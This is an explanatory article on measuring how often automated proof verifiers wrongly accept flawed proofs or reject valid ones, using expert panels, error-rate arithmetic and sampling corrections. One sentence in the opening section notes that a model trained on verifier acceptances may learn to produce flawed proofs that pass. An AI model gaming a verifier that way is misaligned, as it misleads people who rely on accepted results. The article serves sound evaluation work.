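# Measuring how often automated proof and claim verifiers are wrong, using expert panels

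## What a verifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated verifier is a computer system that accepts or rejects a mathematical or formal claim, usually submitted with a proof. It can be wrong in two ways, by accepting a flawed claim or by rejecting a valid one. Neither mistake is visible from the verdict alone, so to measure how often they happen, researchers have to compare the verdicts with a more trustworthy source. In most studies, this is a panel of mathematicians who judge the same claims independently.

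Filtering is the most obvious use for the error rates. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half of them were still unverified at release, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Specialists cannot read all such manuscripts. Anyone who uses a verifier to filter them needs to know how many incorrect papers the verifier accepts and how many correct ones it rejects.

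Benchmark scores depend on verifiers too. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a collection of research-level problems in theoretical computer science, counts a proof as a success when at least two of three separately sampled runs of GPT-5.5 pass it. One of its authors read ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. That is somewhat reassuring, but the sample was small and included none of the proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected. Verifiers can also reject correct answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that another benchmark, which has a custom checking program for each problem, dropped two problems in July 2026 because their programs could miss correct solutions. In training, a developer who rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for the flawed proofs that the verifier accepts, and the model may learn to write more of them.

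### Prose proofs, formal proofs and the systems that check them

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose, leaving out steps they consider routine and trusting the reader to supply them. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) say in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that the resulting ambiguities, unstated assumptions and leaps make errors hard to pin down. A machine-checkable proof spells out every inference in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, whose core (the kernel) tests each step against fixed logical rules. This test requires no judgment, but someone must first judge whether the formal statement means what the original claim meant, a question known as statement fidelity. Only a tiny proportion of the research literature exists in Lean, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) note in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, so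 a formal proof also has fewer known results to build on.

The most popular verifier for prose proofs is a judge, a language model that receives the problem and the proof and returns a verdict. Naik and colleagues, for example, gave six models Olympiad problems with proofs and asked for "correct" or "incorrect" and an explanation. Many systems call the judge several times, and the rule for combining the answers affects which errors they make. Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, ran eight reviews of each proof and accepted it only if none of them found a substantive error. Compared with a majority vote over the same eight reviews, this unanimous rule accepts at most as many flawed proofs and rejects at least as many valid ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, split the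 work between two sets of calls. One set searches the proof piece by piece for possible errors, and the other checks whether each suspected error is real and serious. A single confirmed error is enough to reject the proof.

Some developers train a grader on marks that human experts gave to earlier proofs. OPC-R1-8B, a small open-weight model, was trained this way on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of human-graded proofs by language models. Graders of this size are cheap to run, but *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested OPC-R1-8B and two other inexpensive models as judges of correctness and rejected them as either too inaccurate or biased towards the proofs of certain models. A biased grader's error rate depends on which model wrote the proof, and a single overall figure hides that difference.

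A proof assistant can also check proofs written in prose if an automatic translator first converts them into formal language. *LeanSide* (2026) describes such a system. Experts reviewed all 137 proofs from its user studies and found 56 fully correct. The system had marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so it rejected 15 of the 56 valid proofs (27%). The kernel's exactness does not prevent such rejections, because a valid proof still fails if the translator garbles it or cannot fill in a step.

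Some verifiers combine these methods. The verifier for Lean statements in *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) uses three checks. Language models compare the formal text with the original, a numerical routine evaluates both sides of an identity at sample points, and a third check looks for statements that are empty or rest on contradictory hypotheses. A statement must pass all three to be accepted. Mei and Douglas chose this strict rule because they would rather flag a correct statement than miss an incorrect one.

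### The two-by-two table

Each claim has a reference label, which is the panel's final verdict of "valid" or "flawed", and a verdict from the verifier. Evaluating any verifier requires four counts, one for each combination of label and verdict.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: valid | a | b | a + b |
| Reference label: flawed | c | d | c + d |
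| Total | a + c | b + d | N |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of flawed claims that the verifier accepts, c / (c + d). The false-rejection rate is the share of valid claims that it rejects, b / (a + b). Both divide by a row total, so the first describes the verifier's behaviour only on flawed claims and the second only on valid ones.

A person holding an accepted proof instead wants to know how likely the proof is to be wrong. This probability is the false discovery rate, c / (a + c), which divides by a column total. This rate depends on the base rate, (a + b) / N, which is the share of valid claims in the whole population.

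Other common measures use the same counts. Sensitivity, also called recall, is a / (a + b), or one minus the false-rejection rate. Specificity is d / (c + d), or one minus the false-acceptance rate. Precision is a / (a + c), or one minus the false discovery rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which equals 2a / (2a + b + c). It leaves out d, the flawed claims that the verifier correctly rejects.

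Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, so it doesn't show which kind a verifier makes more often. A verifier that accepts 10% of flawed proofs and rejects 20% of valid ones scores 85%, and so does one that accepts 20% of flawed proofs and rejects 10% of valid ones. The second is much worse for someone about to build on the accepted results, because it accepts flawed proofs twice as often.

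### What the base rate does

If a verifier with a false-acceptance rate of 10% and a false-rejection rate of 20% checks 1,000 claims, of which 600 are valid, it accepts 480 of the valid claims and 40 of the 400 flawed ones, so 7.7% of its 520 acceptances are wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims are valid, the same verifier accepts 40 valid claims and 95 of the 950 flawed ones, so 70% of its 135 acceptances are wrong.

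| Measure | 600 valid of 1,000 | 50 valid of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate | 10% | 10% |
| False-rejection rate | 20% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy, (a + d) / N | 84% | 89.5% |
| Precision | 92.3% | 29.6% |
| False discovery rate | 7.7% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 85.7% | 43.2% |

Accuracy is higher in the second column, even though the list of accepted proofs is nearly useless. A program that rejected everything would be even more accurate, at 95%, but it would never find a valid proof. Valid solutions to hard open problems are also rare, so Nie and colleagues reject accuracy as a target.

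Writing π for the base rate, FAR for the false-acceptance rate and FRR for the false-rejection rate, the general formula is

false discovery rate = (1 − π) × FAR / [(1 − π) × FAR + π × (1 − FRR)].

The false discovery rate is easier to reason about as odds. Among accepted claims, the ratio of flawed to valid equals (1 − π) / π multiplied by FAR / (1 − FRR). For the verifier in the example, the last factor is 0.10 / 0.80, or one eighth. Wrong acceptances therefore outnumber right ones when the population has more than eight flawed claims for every valid one, which is a base rate below about 11%. To bring the false discovery rate back to 7.7% when 5% of claims are valid, the false-acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.35%. Halving the false-rejection rate to 10% would only lower the false discovery rate from 70% to 68%.

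Nie and colleagues express the same relation as the number of accepted candidates that experts must review for each valid one they find, which is 1 + (1 − π) × FAR / [π × (1 − FRR)]. In the example, this number is 1.08 at a base rate of 60% and 3.4 at 5%.

Something close to the second case happened in December 2025, when Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 problems then listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions. The agent's own verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed, a false discovery rate of 68.5%. The team did not grade the answers the verifier held back, so these counts give only a minimum for the false-acceptance rate. If we count one final answer per problem, leave out the 12 ambiguous ones and assume that all 488 ungraded answers were flawed, the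 rate is 137 out of 625, or about 22%. Any valid answer among the 488 would make it higher. The figures also depend on what counts as valid. Only 13 of the 200 answers addressed the problem as intended, and by that standard 93.5% of the graded acceptances were wrong.

Mei and Douglas's results show this effect more clearly, although they do not point it out. They used GPT-5.5 alone, as a baseline, to judge whether Lean statements matched their sources. On their own set of statements about special functions, where 39% of the items were correct, 15.7% of the acceptances were wrong. On a set of graduate-level problems, where 70% were correct, 4.4% of the acceptances were wrong. The model accepted incorrect statements at nearly the same rate in both sets, 28 of 289 (9.7%) in the first and 10 of 106 (9.4%) in the second, so most of the gap comes from the different proportions of correct statements.

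The base rate also distorts any score that counts acceptances. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected share of acceptances as (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π + (1 − specificity), where π is the base rate. For the verifier above, that is 0.7π + 0.1. A model whose proofs are valid 60% of the time would score 52% with this verifier, and one whose proofs are valid 5% of the time would score 13.5%. The two kinds of error cancel at a base rate of one third. Scores are too high for models below that rate and too low for models above it, and a true gap of ten points between two models shrinks to seven.

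### Recovering the rate a paper means

The two errors have no standard names. The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on what an author treats as the positive finding. Naik and colleagues treat an error in the proof as positive, so a false negative is a flawed proof that the verifier accepts. Nie and colleagues treat a valid solution as positive, so a false negative is a valid proof that the verifier rejects. A low "false negative rate" is therefore good for people who rely on accepted proofs in the first paper, and for people who write valid proofs in the second. Names that seem self-explanatory can also mislead. Fang and colleagues define their "false-acceptance rate" as the probability that the human label is "wrong" given that the verifier accepted, which is the false discovery rate.

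| Work | Its term | Counts | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | false-acceptance rate | c / (a + c) | false discovery rate |
| Fang and colleagues | false-rejection rate | b / (b + d) | share of rejected claims that are valid |
| Naik and colleagues | false negative rate | c / (c + d) | false-acceptance rate |
| Naik and colleagues | false positive rate | b / (a + b) | false-rejection rate |
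| Nie and colleagues | false negative rate | b / (a + b) | false-rejection rate |
| Mei and Douglas | accepted-error rate | c / (a + c) | false discovery rate |

Readers can avoid this confusion by checking an error rate's denominator rather than its name. Four counts are enough to complete the two-by-two table by subtraction: valid claims, flawed claims, claims the verifier accepted, and flawed claims it accepted.

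Mei and Douglas report the share of accepted statements that are incorrect, but their abstract describes the measure as "the fraction of incorrect statements accepted by the verification method", which most readers would take for a false-acceptance rate. For GPT-5.5 on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, they list 163 correct and 204 incorrect statements, with 176 acceptances, of which 26 were incorrect. So a = 176 − 26 = 150, b = 163 − 150 = 13, c = 26 and d = 204 − 26 = 178. The false-acceptance rate is 26 out of 204 incorrect statements, or 12.7%, while the figure they report is 26 out of 176 acceptances, or 14.8%. The false-rejection rate is 13 out of 163, or 8.0%.

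Some papers print percentages without counts. If they give the false discovery rate, the base rate π and the overall share of claims accepted, A, the other two rates still follow:

false-acceptance rate = false discovery rate × A / (1 − π)

false-rejection rate = 1 − (1 − false discovery rate) × A / π.

In the first column of the worked example, the verifier accepts 0.077 × 0.52 / 0.40 ≈ 10% of invalid claims and rejects 1 − 0.923 × 0.52 / 0.60 ≈ 20% of valid ones. All three inputs must describe the same population of claims. A false discovery rate from a test set that is half valid is a poor guide to how often a verifier's acceptances are wrong in a search where one candidate in twenty is right.

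## Setting the standard of correctness and running the expert panel

All four counts in the two-by-two table depend on what the experts mean by "valid". If they work this out as they go, the standard can change from one proof to the next, and anyone who knows the verifier's verdicts may be tempted to adjust it. The team running the measurement should therefore write down the rules for judging validity before anyone grades a proof.

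### What the experts judge

Experts must judge the same thing as the verifier, whether that is the theorem, the proof or each step. Checking only the final answer can miss many invalid proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports expert grades for 5,062 proofs that language models wrote for competition problems. In one part of the corpus, graders checked the reasoning in solutions that all had the correct final answer. Requiring valid reasoning as well lowered o3's score by almost 30% and Gemini-2.5-Pro's by 8%. If the graders had checked only the answers, they would have labelled all of these proofs valid, and a verifier's correct rejections of the flawed ones would have been counted as false rejections.

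A verdict on the whole proof suits most measurements. Labelling every step gives more detail but takes longer, and experts agree less about what kind of error a proof contains than about whether it succeeds.

The rules also have to cover proofs that contain more than one argument. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written competition proofs that experts scored from 0 to 7. Some of these proofs start down a wrong path, then start again and finish correctly. The experts graded the final argument, while the paper's automated grader often gave such proofs close to zero for the early mistakes. Whether those low scores count as grader errors depends on the rule for false starts.

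Another rule should cover correct proofs of something the problem's author didn't intend. In the Aletheia run on Erdős problems, counting such proofs as wrong raised the share of wrong acceptances from 68.5% to 93.5%.

### Fatal flaws, minor flaws and the pass mark

Few prose proofs are perfect, so the experts need to know which flaws should fail a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues told their graders to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 of 7 points in a competition, and gave examples of flaws that should fail a proof and flaws that should not.

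| Minor flaws (the proof can still pass) | Fatal flaws (the proof fails) |
|---|---|
| A small computational slip with an easy fix | Missing algebra-heavy computations, even with an outline of the method |
| A missing edge case that is easy to settle | A general claim that rests on a pattern, with no proof |
| A skipped step that follows with little work | A claim that a step is trivial when the reason is not immediately obvious |
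| | A citation of a theorem that does not exist or that a quick search does not find |

These rules suit a competition. The models were told not to skip steps, so it was fair to mark them down for doing so. Research papers skip far more steps, and their readers don't mind. In a study by Weber and Czocher, mathematicians accepted a gap less readily in a proof meant to establish a new result than in one written for recreation, and they considered whether the intended reader could fill it. The written rules should therefore specify a purpose and a reader, for example "a specialist deciding whether to cite this result".

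The verifier needs the same rules as the panel. Otherwise, a strict verifier and a lenient panel would disagree about many proofs even if both had found the same flaws. Dekoninck and colleagues put the 5-out-of-7 standard and its examples into the prompt for the models they tested as judges.

If the experts give scores, the team also has to choose the cutoff between "valid" and "flawed", which can change the error rates a great deal. Suppose experts give 40 of 100 proofs full marks, 10 a score of 5 or 6, and 50 a lower score. The verifier accepts all 40 proofs with full marks, 8 of the middle 10 and 4 of the bottom 50.

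| | Pass mark of 5 | Pass mark of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 50 | 40 |
| Flawed proofs | 50 | 60 |
| False-acceptance rate | 4/50 = 8% | 12/60 = 20% |
| False-rejection rate | 2/50 = 4% | 0/40 = 0% |
| False discovery rate | 4/52 = 7.7% | 12/52 = 23.1% |

The verifier's verdicts are identical in both columns, so a team that chose the pass mark after seeing the results could more than halve the false-acceptance rate without improving the verifier. Also publishing the original scores lets readers apply a stricter or looser standard.

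### Ambiguous items and the version under test

Some proofs will not get a clear verdict, because the problem is badly worded, the graders lack the right background or the flaw is borderline. Graders for the Open Proof Corpus could report a malformed problem, which removed it from the data. They could also abstain, or give a verdict and mark it as uncertain. Fewer than 3% of the proofs in the corpus have a verdict marked as uncertain.

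A verifier probably makes more mistakes on ambiguous items than on clear ones, so dropping them is likely to make it look more accurate than it is. Reporting the error rate both with all ambiguous items counted as valid and with all counted as flawed avoids this problem. In the Aletheia run, 12 of the 212 accepted answers were ambiguous. The false discovery rate is 64.6% if all 12 were valid and 70.3% if all 12 were flawed.

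The team must also hold constant the verifier's exact model version, its prompt, any tools or reference material, the number of reviews per proof and the rule for combining them. Reference material matters a lot. An o3-based grader that Ma and colleagues tested missed the experts' score by an average of 1.68 points when it saw only the problem and the proof, and by 0.96 points when it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme. Open problems have no reference solution, so the lower error is weak evidence of how the grader would do on them.

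A verifier should be tuned on different proofs from those used to measure its error. Ma and colleagues compared many configurations on ProofBench, and the best one's average error of 0.93 points comes from those same proofs. The best of many noisy results tends to look a little better than it is, so that configuration would probably do slightly worse on new proofs.

### The panel's work

The first step is to match experts to fields. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians working in their own areas, and each problem's author grades the models' proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). The Open Proof Corpus used 13 graders, all former competitors who had reached the International Mathematical Olympiad or the last stages of national selection for it. That is reasonable for a corpus in which about 84% of the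 problems are at high-school level, and the organisers did not assign graders undergraduate problems they weren't qualified to judge. The same panel would be a poor choice for *QEDBench* (2026), which covers upper-undergraduate and early graduate mathematics.

A poor match between grader and problem can make a verifier look less accurate than it is. When Schmitt and colleagues asked other mathematicians to regrade some answers, the new graders sometimes marked a solution as incorrect because they didn't know that a result the model cited exists and applies. If a verifier had accepted such a proof, the team would have counted that as a false acceptance.

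Graders next train on a pilot set of proofs. For the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced graders began with about 300 proofs, roughly 35% of which were each graded by two people. The organisers used the graders' disagreements to find and rewrite unclear instructions. For ProofBench, two experts independently scored 108 solutions to 36 problems, discussed their differences and refined the rules before the main grading. If the rules change after a pilot, the pilot proofs should be regraded or left out of the final sample.

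During the main grading, the experts should not see the verifier's verdict or the author's name. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) showed nine mathematicians the same short proofs with small omissions twice, saying first that a colleague had presented them in a lecture and later that a student had written them. Most of the mathematicians accepted the colleague's version and were more critical of the student's. One had assumed that the colleague's proof "was going to be correct and good".

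The order was the same for everyone, so some of the extra criticism may have come from reading the proof a second time. Teachers also have good reasons to demand more detail from students. Still, experts could easily give a famous model the benefit of the doubt in the same way. IMProofBench guards against this by labelling the answers A, B, C, in a different random order for each grader, and revealing the models' names only after the grader has graded all the answers to a question.

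Even with the names hidden, the answers a grader has already read to a problem can influence how they grade the next one. Schmitt and colleagues saw different models take the same wrong shortcut, and a grader who keeps seeing a shortcut can mistake it for common knowledge.

At least two experts should grade each proof independently, but many studies can do this for only part of the sample. About 10% of the Open Proof Corpus and 41% of ProofBench went to more than one grader. ProofBench's experts worked together in meeting rooms, supervised by a PhD student and a professor. Ma and colleagues describe the double grades as independent, but people in one room can easily pick up each other's opinions. It is safer to use a grading website that hides every grade until both experts have submitted theirs.

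An expert who rejects a proof should write down the first substantive error, where it occurs, why it is wrong and whether a short repair exists. A colleague can check a specific objection much faster than a whole proof. The note also shows whether the verifier found the real error, since a verifier that rejects a flawed proof because of an imaginary error is still scored as correct. Locating the error can take most of the grader's time. According to Schmitt and colleagues, a model's proof often has a single false claim or unjustified simplification, stated confidently as a well-known result.

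Adjudication settles the remaining disagreements. In ProofBench, two experts discussed a proof if their scores were more than one point apart. They first had to agree on a band: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) or fully correct (7). This works well for scores but can miss disagreements about validity. Scores of 4 and 5, for example, would not trigger a discussion, but they fall on opposite sides of the Open Proof Corpus's pass mark. If the final label is "valid" or "flawed", every split verdict should go to adjudication, preferably by a third expert who reads both sets of notes without knowing what the verifier decided. Proofs that remain unresolved fall under the rule for ambiguous items.

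### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It should be calculated from the grades they gave before any discussion, because discussion removes disagreements. In the Open Proof Corpus, raw agreement was 90.4% among the proofs with two grades.

Some of this agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by comparing the observed agreement, p<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, p<sub>e</sub>:

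κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Dekoninck and colleagues give enough information for a rough calculation. About 43% of the proofs in the corpus are correct, so assume that each grader passes 43% of the proofs with two grades. For every 1,000 such proofs, the table would look like this:

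| | Grader B: valid | Grader B: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: valid | 382 | 48 | 430 |
| Grader A: flawed | 48 | 522 | 570 |
| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

The graders agree on 382 + 522 = 904 proofs. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "valid" with probability 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.185 and "flawed" with probability 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.325, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.510. Kappa is therefore (0.904 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510) = 0.80, which means the graders achieved about 80% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

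The same raw agreement can be no better than chance if valid proofs are rare. Suppose that each grader passes only 50 of 1,000 proofs and that they again disagree on 96. They then agree that 902 proofs are flawed and that 2 are valid. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.01. Although the graders agree on 90.4% of the proofs, their verdicts don't reliably identify the valid ones. Valid proofs may well be this rare in a study of a verifier for open problems, so the study should report the full table of both graders' verdicts along with kappa.

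Kappa also can't detect mistakes that both graders make, because two experts who overlook the same gap count as agreeing. Correcting for such errors requires other methods.

### How far experts agree

Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians independently grade answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgments. The two scores were identical in 81 pairs (56.2%), one point apart in 48, and two or three points apart in 15. The "≈90%" agreement in the main text of the paper includes all pairs with scores no more than one point apart (89.6%).

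On a scale with only four scores, two graders who picked at random would be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time and would match exactly 25% of the time. With 25% as the chance level, kappa for exact agreement is about 0.42, and it would be lower if both graders favoured the same scores. The two percentages also don't show how many of the 63 mismatched pairs disagree about whether a solution is complete, so agreement on that question could be anywhere between 56% and 100%.

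The extra graders knew less about each problem's field than its author did, so Schmitt and colleagues expect the problem authors' grades to be more reliable. This is plausible, but testing it would require a second specialist for each problem.

Agreement also depended on what the graders were asked. They gave the same answer 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, 74.4% on whether the model had made up facts, and only 66.7% on whether its logic was wrong. This is a good reason to record where an error occurs as well as its category.

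| | Schmitt and colleagues | Dekoninck and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Research-level problems | Competition problems, mostly high-school level | Competition problems |
| Main graders | Authors of the problems | 13 former Olympiad-level competitors | Five experts with Putnam or Olympiad experience |
| Scale | 0 to 3 | Correct or incorrect | 0 to 7 |
| Items with more than one grader | 43 questions | About 10% of proofs | 41% of proofs |
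| Agreement | 56.2% exact, 89.6% within one point | 90.4% | 87.5% within one point |

The agreement figures in this table are not comparable, because the scales and the material differ.

One reason experts disagree may be that they hold different standards of proof. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a single argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who had accepted it did not change their minds when shown an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

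That last result suggests that many of the mathematicians disagreed about whether the flaw mattered, since pointing it out made little difference. Discussion alone may therefore not settle a panel's disputes. If it does, the panel may have adopted the view of the more confident grader, who in this study was usually the one who said "invalid". The mix of pure and applied mathematicians on a panel could also shift its labels.

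A single argument can't show how common such disputes are. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) gave 94 mathematicians five arguments to judge. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. They also regarded the two disputed arguments as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) also found that mathematicians broadly agreed when judging written explanations of what a proof is, although people can agree on a definition and still apply it differently.

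Experts seem to agree much less about the quality of a proof than about its validity. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked mathematicians to rate one proof and found widespread disagreement about its precision, intricacy, usefulness and beauty. A panel should therefore keep its verdict on a proof's correctness separate from any opinion of its quality.

The coordinator of the Open Proof Corpus reviewed the split verdicts and found that most came from errors one grader had overlooked, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. The workload may have contributed, since thirteen people graded more than 5,000 proofs in four weeks, or about 14 proofs per person per day if they took no days off. Written rules help when experts disagree about standards, but catching an overlooked error takes a second reader or more time.

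### How AI output gets into the labels

An expert panel is only useful as a check if its labels are independent of the verifier. Hiding the verifier's verdict from the experts isn't always enough, because they may see other material from the same model or a related one.

In ProofBench, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the marking schemes that the experts used, wrote a third of the proofs, and was one of the models that Ma and colleagues tested as graders. The experts were told to treat the schemes as a reference and to give credit for other valid approaches, and they considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. They could also read an AI-generated judgment of each proof before choosing a score. An expert who reads one first may look for the errors it mentions and miss others.

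Part of the agreement between the o3-based grader and the experts came from their using the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues replaced the grader's scheme, its average distance from the experts' scores rose from 0.96 points to 1.16 with a new scheme from Gemini and to 1.20 with one from o3.

The Open Proof Corpus took more care. After several hundred proofs, it began showing graders a summary by o4-mini listing up to four possible problems in each proof. The model was told not to give a verdict. Graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the study compared how often o4-mini's own verdicts as a judge matched the human grades before and after the change. It found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias.

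This test can rule out a large effect. If the graders had agreed with o4-mini on 84% of proofs before the change and had then started deferring to it on half of the rest, agreement would have risen to 92%, and the organisers would almost certainly have noticed.

This is much weaker evidence against small effects. With 300 proofs before the change and 3,000 after it, a shift of about four percentage points could be sampling noise. During the grading, the organisers also added harder problems, replaced one of the models that wrote the proofs and kept improving the instructions. Any of these changes could have hidden an effect of the summaries.

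Overall agreement can stay the same while the labels change. The prompt instructed o4-mini to be critical and to report anything doubtful, so the summaries might have made graders stricter with every proof. In the following invented example, o4-mini accepts 500 of 1,000 proofs both before and after the change.

| | Before summaries | After summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini rejects, grader says flawed | 430 | 450 |
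| o4-mini rejects, grader says valid | 70 | 50 |
| o4-mini accepts, grader says flawed | 90 | 110 |
| o4-mini accepts, grader says valid | 410 | 390 |
| Agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Measured false-acceptance rate | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Measured false-rejection rate | 14.6% | 11.4% |

The graders now call 560 proofs flawed instead of 520, and both error rates have changed, but the agreement is still 84%, so the test would detect no change. It also could not show whether the stricter labels were more accurate, which would take a careful check by experts who had not seen the summaries.

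A randomised comparison would be more informative. For each proof with two graders, the organisers could show the summary to one grader chosen at random. They could then compare the verdicts of graders who saw the summary with those of graders who didn't, separately for the proofs that the verifier accepts and those it rejects. Dekoninck and colleagues did leave the summaries out of their experiments in which o4-mini chose the best of several proofs.

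If a team wants to use AI comments to catch overlooked errors, it can ask experts to submit a blind grade before showing them the comments. The blind grades provide the main error rates, and the team can report separately how many verdicts changed. Reopening only the labels that contradict the verifier would make the measured error rates too low, because it would correct the experts' mistakes that count against the verifier and leave the ones that count in its favour.

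## Choosing which claims the experts grade

Panels rarely have time to grade everything a verifier has checked. If a panel can grade only a few hundred claims, accepted claims are a natural choice because people will rely on them, and grading them is enough to estimate the false discovery rate. Estimating the false-acceptance or false-rejection rate also requires grading some rejected claims, because both rates depend on how many rejected claims are valid, and the verifier's log shows only how many were rejected.

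### Verification bias and its correction

Many teams that grade rejected claims grade a smaller share of them than of the accepted ones. This does no harm if the analysis accounts for it, but if the team treats the graded claims as representative of all claims, its estimates of both error rates can be badly wrong. This mistake is called verification bias, a term from medicine, where doctors are more likely to order a biopsy for a patient whose screening test was positive. Researchers who judge the test only by the patients who had a biopsy will overlook many of the cancers that the test missed.

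Take the verifier from the earlier example, with a false-acceptance rate of 10% and a false-rejection rate of 20%, and 1,000 claims of which 600 are valid. Experts grade all 520 accepted claims and a random 48 of the 480 rejected ones. On average, they would find the following:

| | Accepted | Rejected and graded | Rejected in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 480 | 12 | 120 |
| Flawed | 40 | 36 | 360 |
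| Total | 520 | 48 | 480 |

Among the graded claims, the false-rejection rate is 12 out of 492, or 2.4%, and the false-acceptance rate is 40 out of 76, or 52.6%. Both are wrong as estimates of how often the verifier rejects valid claims and accepts flawed ones overall.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes (1983) gave the standard correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. For a verifier, it works as follows. The team first calculates the share of valid claims separately among the graded acceptances and the graded rejections. It then applies each share to all the claims with that verdict, including those that nobody graded, and calculates the error rates from the completed table. If A is the share of all claims that the verifier accepts, v<sub>A</sub> the share of graded acceptances that are valid and v<sub>R</sub> the share of graded rejections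 that are valid, then

false-acceptance rate = A × (1 − v<sub>A</sub>) / [A × (1 − v<sub>A</sub>) + (1 − A) × (1 − v<sub>R</sub>)]

false-rejection rate = (1 − A) × v<sub>R</sub> / [A × v<sub>A</sub> + (1 − A) × v<sub>R</sub>].

In the example, A is 0.52, v<sub>A</sub> is 480/520 and v<sub>R</sub> is 12/48. The formulas return 10% and 20%, the true rates.

The correction's one assumption is that the choice of claims to grade depends only on what the team recorded. Valid and flawed claims must be equally likely to reach the experts when they have the same verdict and match on any other recorded characteristic that influenced the choice.

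This assumption is easy to break with good intentions. Suppose a coordinator skims the rejected claims and sends the experts 48 that look promising, and that this makes a valid claim three times as likely as a flawed one to be sampled. The experts would then find 24 valid claims and 24 flawed ones. The correction would give a false-rejection rate of 33% and a false-acceptance rate of 14%, and no one could detect the problem from the grades.

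The coordinator's impressions could still be useful if they were recorded. The team could sort every rejected claim into "promising" and "unpromising", draw at random from both groups, and apply the correction within each group. Drawing at random with known probabilities guarantees that the assumption holds.

Experts can bias the random sample by returning proofs they find long or unpleasant. If the coordinator replaces these with easier ones, the sample no longer represents the population. The team should list every assigned proof that an expert returns without a verdict and treat it as unresolved.

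### What different samples can estimate

The simplest design is a random sample of all the claims, in which each claim is equally likely to be chosen. The graded claims then represent the population, so the team can calculate every rate directly from their two-by-two table.

A simple random sample may leave some cells of the table almost empty. In the population with 50 valid claims out of 1,000, the same verifier accepts 40 valid and 95 flawed claims and rejects 10 valid and 855 flawed ones. A simple random sample of 200 would contain about 27 accepted claims and about 10 valid ones. The estimated false discovery rate would depend on those 27 grades and the estimated false-rejection rate on those 10, and the experts would spend most of their time on flawed claims that the verifier had correctly rejected.

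A stratified sample divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws from each separately. If the strata are the two verdicts, the team could grade 100 acceptances and 100 rejections. The false discovery rate would then be estimated from 100 grades instead of 27. To estimate the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, the team would weight each graded claim by one divided by its probability of selection. An accepted claim has a weight of 135/100 = 1.35, and a rejected claim has a weight of 865/100 = 8.65. The false-acceptance rate is the total weight of the flawed claims that the verifier accepted, divided by the total weight of all the flawed claims. The false-rejection rate is the corresponding weighted share of valid claims that the verifier rejected. When the strata are the verdicts, this method is equivalent to the Begg–Greenes correction.

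Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate would still be imprecise because the 100 graded rejections can be expected to include only about one valid claim. The estimated false-rejection rate would be 0% if the experts found no valid claims, about 18% if they found one, and about 30% if they found two.

If the verifier takes several votes, the team can choose claims more efficiently by stratifying on the vote count. Valid claims that the verifier rejects probably tend to be near misses, with most of the votes in their favour. The experts find more of these wrongly rejected claims for the same amount of work if they grade a larger share of the near misses.

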